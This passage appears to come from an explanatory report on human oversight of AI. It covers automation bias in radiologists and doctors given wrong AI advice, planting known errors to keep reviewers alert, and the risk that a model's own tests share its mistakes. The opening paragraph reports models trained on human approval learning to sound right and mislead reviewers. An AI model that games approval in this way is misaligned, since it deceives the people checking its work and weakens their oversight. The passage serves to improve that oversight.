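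Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, but they had learned to win approval, and sounding right was one way to do so. They were small by today's standards and the reviewers were short of time, so the size of the effect may differ for a senior engineer examining code from a current system. The same risk could still arise wherever developers train on human approval and the approvers cannot check everything.

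Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI advice, but even highly experienced reviewers can be misled. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

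General training in AI may not be enough. In a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), doctors who had completed a course on using AI received AI advice that contained deliberate errors in some cases. They scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for colleagues who saw advice without the errors. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, as Article 14 would require, but this did not ensure that they noticed the errors.

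The prevalence arithmetic applies here too. If an AI system is wrong once in a hundred answers, its reviewers will see few mistakes and have good reason to relax after a long run of correct answers. Planting known errors could keep them alert and show how many they catch, as planted fakes could for scans.

Reviewers of code and mathematics have an advantage over a radiologist looking at a suspicious X-ray, because they can run the program, or have a computer check the proof, without knowing where either came from. This outside evidence is often easy to get, but its value depends on who supplied it. If the model that wrote a program also wrote its tests, both may rest on the same misunderstanding of the task, in which case the tests will pass even though the program is wrong.
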